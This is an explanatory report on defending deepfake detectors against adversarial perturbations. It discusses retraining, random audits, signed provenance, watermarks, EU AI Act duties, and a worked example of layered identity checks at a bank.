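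Repairing a model is harder still. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that perturbations transfer between models, so a retrained model may have the same weakness as the one it replaced. Evtimov and colleagues found that replacing a model also causes practical problems, because other software often expects its outputs to follow a certain distribution. Some systems had to run the old and new versions side by side until the new one had processed enough data. A retrained detector may likewise need a new threshold before anyone can use its scores. Evtimov and colleagues found it quicker to leave the model unchanged and put separate defences in front of it, which engineers could update as soon as a new attack appeared.

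### Catalogues and incident reports in 2026

Parts of this programme now exist. MITRE's ATLAS is the attack catalogue that Siva Kumar and colleagues asked for, and NIST's classification gives researchers and companies common names for attacks. The CVE list has also proved usable in at least one case: ProofPoint published a notice about the attack on its email filter in response to a CVE entry. But Appel notes that the MITRE and NIST frameworks require training that organisations often lack.

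Appel also reviewed how developers document their models. In one study of published models, fewer than half had a model card, a standard summary of what a model does and how its developers tested it. Fewer than a fifth of those cards had anything under risks and limitations. Appel proposes adding a section on security, where a detector's buyer could see which attacks the developer had tried and whether they were adaptive.

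Incident reporting is less settled. MITRE runs a site for AI incidents, and researchers have proposed several report formats. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, consulted 23 experts and concluded that the purpose of such reports is still undefined. A report that lets engineers reproduce an attack needs different contents from one meant as evidence in court, and both may conflict with privacy or trade secrets. Experts also warned that reports could leak data and that attackers might target the reporting system.

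Their paper concerns AI agents, which act over many steps. A report on a detector's failure could be much simpler, because the failure may involve only one file and one verdict. Another laboratory could probably repeat the test if the report included the file as received, any processing before classification, the model version, the score and the threshold.

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk systems, and users of those systems must keep the logs for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues caution that a slow attack on an agent may come to light only after that period. The same could easily happen with a fake that nobody questions for a year.

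### Managing the risk without a robust model

Raff and colleagues argue that most organisations should try such measures before paying for a robust model. Two of their proposals concern how an operator runs the detector over time.

The first defence is to retrain the model regularly, perhaps every quarter, so that perturbations calculated for the old version stop working. In one cited experiment, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with complete knowledge. Deepfake detectors may benefit less, because attacks in experiments by Mamede and colleagues transferred best between detectors with the same network design or pretraining, and a quarterly update would usually change neither.

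The second is to check a random sample of verdicts carefully, which gives an upper bound on the share of inputs that are attacks (p in their cost model). If experts examine 3,000 randomly chosen images and find no attack, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than one image in 1,000 is an attack that those experts would recognise. That last condition matters a great deal for deepfakes because an expert who judges by eye may miss the same fakes as the detector. The audit should therefore draw on other evidence, such as the original file or the person who took the picture.

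Raff and colleagues use the ProofPoint case to show that an attack can fool a model without defeating the product that uses it. The attack got past one model in the email filter, but other parts of the filter still worked, so Raff and colleagues saw no particular need for a remedy. Their argument is weaker where a detector's output alone decides the outcome.

They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other firms' products, because these face opponents with enough money or motive to justify robust models. For other organisations, they expect that ordinary security will eventually improve until attacking the model is the easiest option left, so they recommend planning for robustness in the long term.

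### Evidence from outside the pixels

A **signed record of origin** lets people check where an image came from without relying on how it looks. A camera or image generator calculates a short code from the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. If someone adds a perturbation afterwards, the file will no longer match the signed code. The main weakness is that most images have no such record and anyone can remove one, so its absence proves little. A valid signature does not prove that a picture is truthful either, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen.

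A **watermark** is a faint pattern that the generator spreads through the image itself, so it can survive if the metadata is lost. Finding one is good evidence that the image is synthetic. But forgers can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or try to damage the pattern by processing the image. They may also be able to fool the program that looks for the pattern with calculated changes to the image, much as they can fool a deepfake detector.

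**Account signals** include an account's age, its earlier posts and other accounts used on the same device. A perturbation does not change them. However, a forger can take over an old account, and many honest people have new ones.

Human examiners can ask where a picture came from, compare it with other views of the event or call the supposed witness, but they are too slow for routine use on a large platform. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of a million photographs a day and each review took two minutes, the platform would need about 210 reviewers working eight hours a day just for the false alarms. Examiners who see the detector's score first may defer to it, in which case their judgement is not independent evidence.

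Combining these sources also creates risks. When Evtimov and colleagues attacked deployed systems, they found that vulnerabilities often came from the rules that combined several models' outputs. For example, if a rule accepts an image that passes any one check, a forger needs to fool only the weakest check.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the article's wording but added a provision that high-risk systems can satisfy its cybersecurity requirements by meeting certain conditions of a separate regulation on the security of digital products.

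The amendments also postponed the duty. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), it will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the areas listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products that already have their own safety rules. As of December 2026, Article 15 therefore did not yet bind anyone who made a detector.

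Whether a detector counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what it is for. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* lists the eight high-risk areas, including biometrics, law enforcement and the administration of justice. A tool that helps police judge whether photographic evidence is reliable would probably count, because Annex III covers systems for evaluating the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations. The list does not include routine moderation on a social media platform, or a bank's check that applicants are who they claim to be, since the biometrics entry exempts systems that only verify identity. Human review of the results does not change the classification, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The Commission's guidelines on these questions, published in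 draft in May 2026, are not strictly binding, but Skadden expects regulators to follow them (*AI Act Update*, 2026).

Article 50 sets labelling duties for those who make and use generators. Providers must mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a form that software can read, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, although providers of generators already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks. The article does not regulate detectors, because they create no synthetic content.

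The duty could still make detection easier. A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 calls for providers to combine signed metadata with invisible watermarks, because no single technique is good enough, and to offer tools that check for these marks, usually for free. IPTC's *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026), from a standards body for the news media, takes the signed metadata to mean records in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording an image's history. But tools that look for signs of forgery in unmarked images are optional. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the code does not class them as mature enough to meet the Act's quality requirements. The code therefore helps least with images from people who remove the marks or use a generator that never added them.

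### A bank's identity check

Suppose a bank lets people open accounts on their phones by submitting a photograph of an identity document and a short video of their face. An attacker could try to replace the camera feed with generated video, as in the Shanghai tax fraud.

The bank's first layer of defence would check that the video came from the phone's camera. If this check works, the attacker has to fool the camera itself, which Evtimov and colleagues found takes considerably more effort. They also noticed that the effect of physical adversarial objects varied from one video frame to the next, which a bank could treat as a warning sign. An attacker who controls the phone's software might still get past the camera check.

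At the next step, the deepfake detector, the bank could allow three attempts and tell applicants only whether it has accepted them or needs more information. This would make a query-based attack impractical for someone with one identity, but it wouldn't prevent a transfer attack. The limit would also lock out some honest customers, and the same ones may fail each time if the detector mistakes their phone camera's output for a deepfake.

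Other evidence then has to catch what the detector misses. Suppose 1% of applications use a fake face, and the bank sees a suspicious device, such as a phone linked to several names, in 60% of those cases and 6% of genuine ones. For each independent piece of evidence,

new odds of a fake = old odds × (how often fakes produce this evidence / how often genuine applications do)

A suspicious device raises the chance of a fake from 1% to about 9%. If the detector normally catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine faces, a flag raises the chance to about 65%, and a pass lowers it to about 1%. But if every fake carries a perturbation that leaves the detector catching only 0.1% of them, a pass barely changes the chance, which stays above 9%. The bank should therefore not let a pass cancel a warning from another source. This would mean reviewing every application from a suspicious device,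 which make up about 6.5% of the total.

For those cases, the bank could ask the applicant to visit a branch. Raff and colleagues recommend something similar for the Shanghai system, where officials could have registered people in person and given each a cryptographic key to prove their identity afterwards. Later checks would then not use the face at all. A bank that required visits from everyone would lose much of the convenience of opening accounts by phone, but it could require them only for doubtful applications and large credit limits.

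Some fakes will still get through, so the bank should also limit what a new account can withdraw or borrow in its first weeks. This reduces the bank's losses from a successful attack, so it has less reason to give up accuracy for a more robust detector. If the bank keeps the original videos for as long as privacy law allows, it can re-examine them when it discovers a fraud and look for other accounts opened in the same way.
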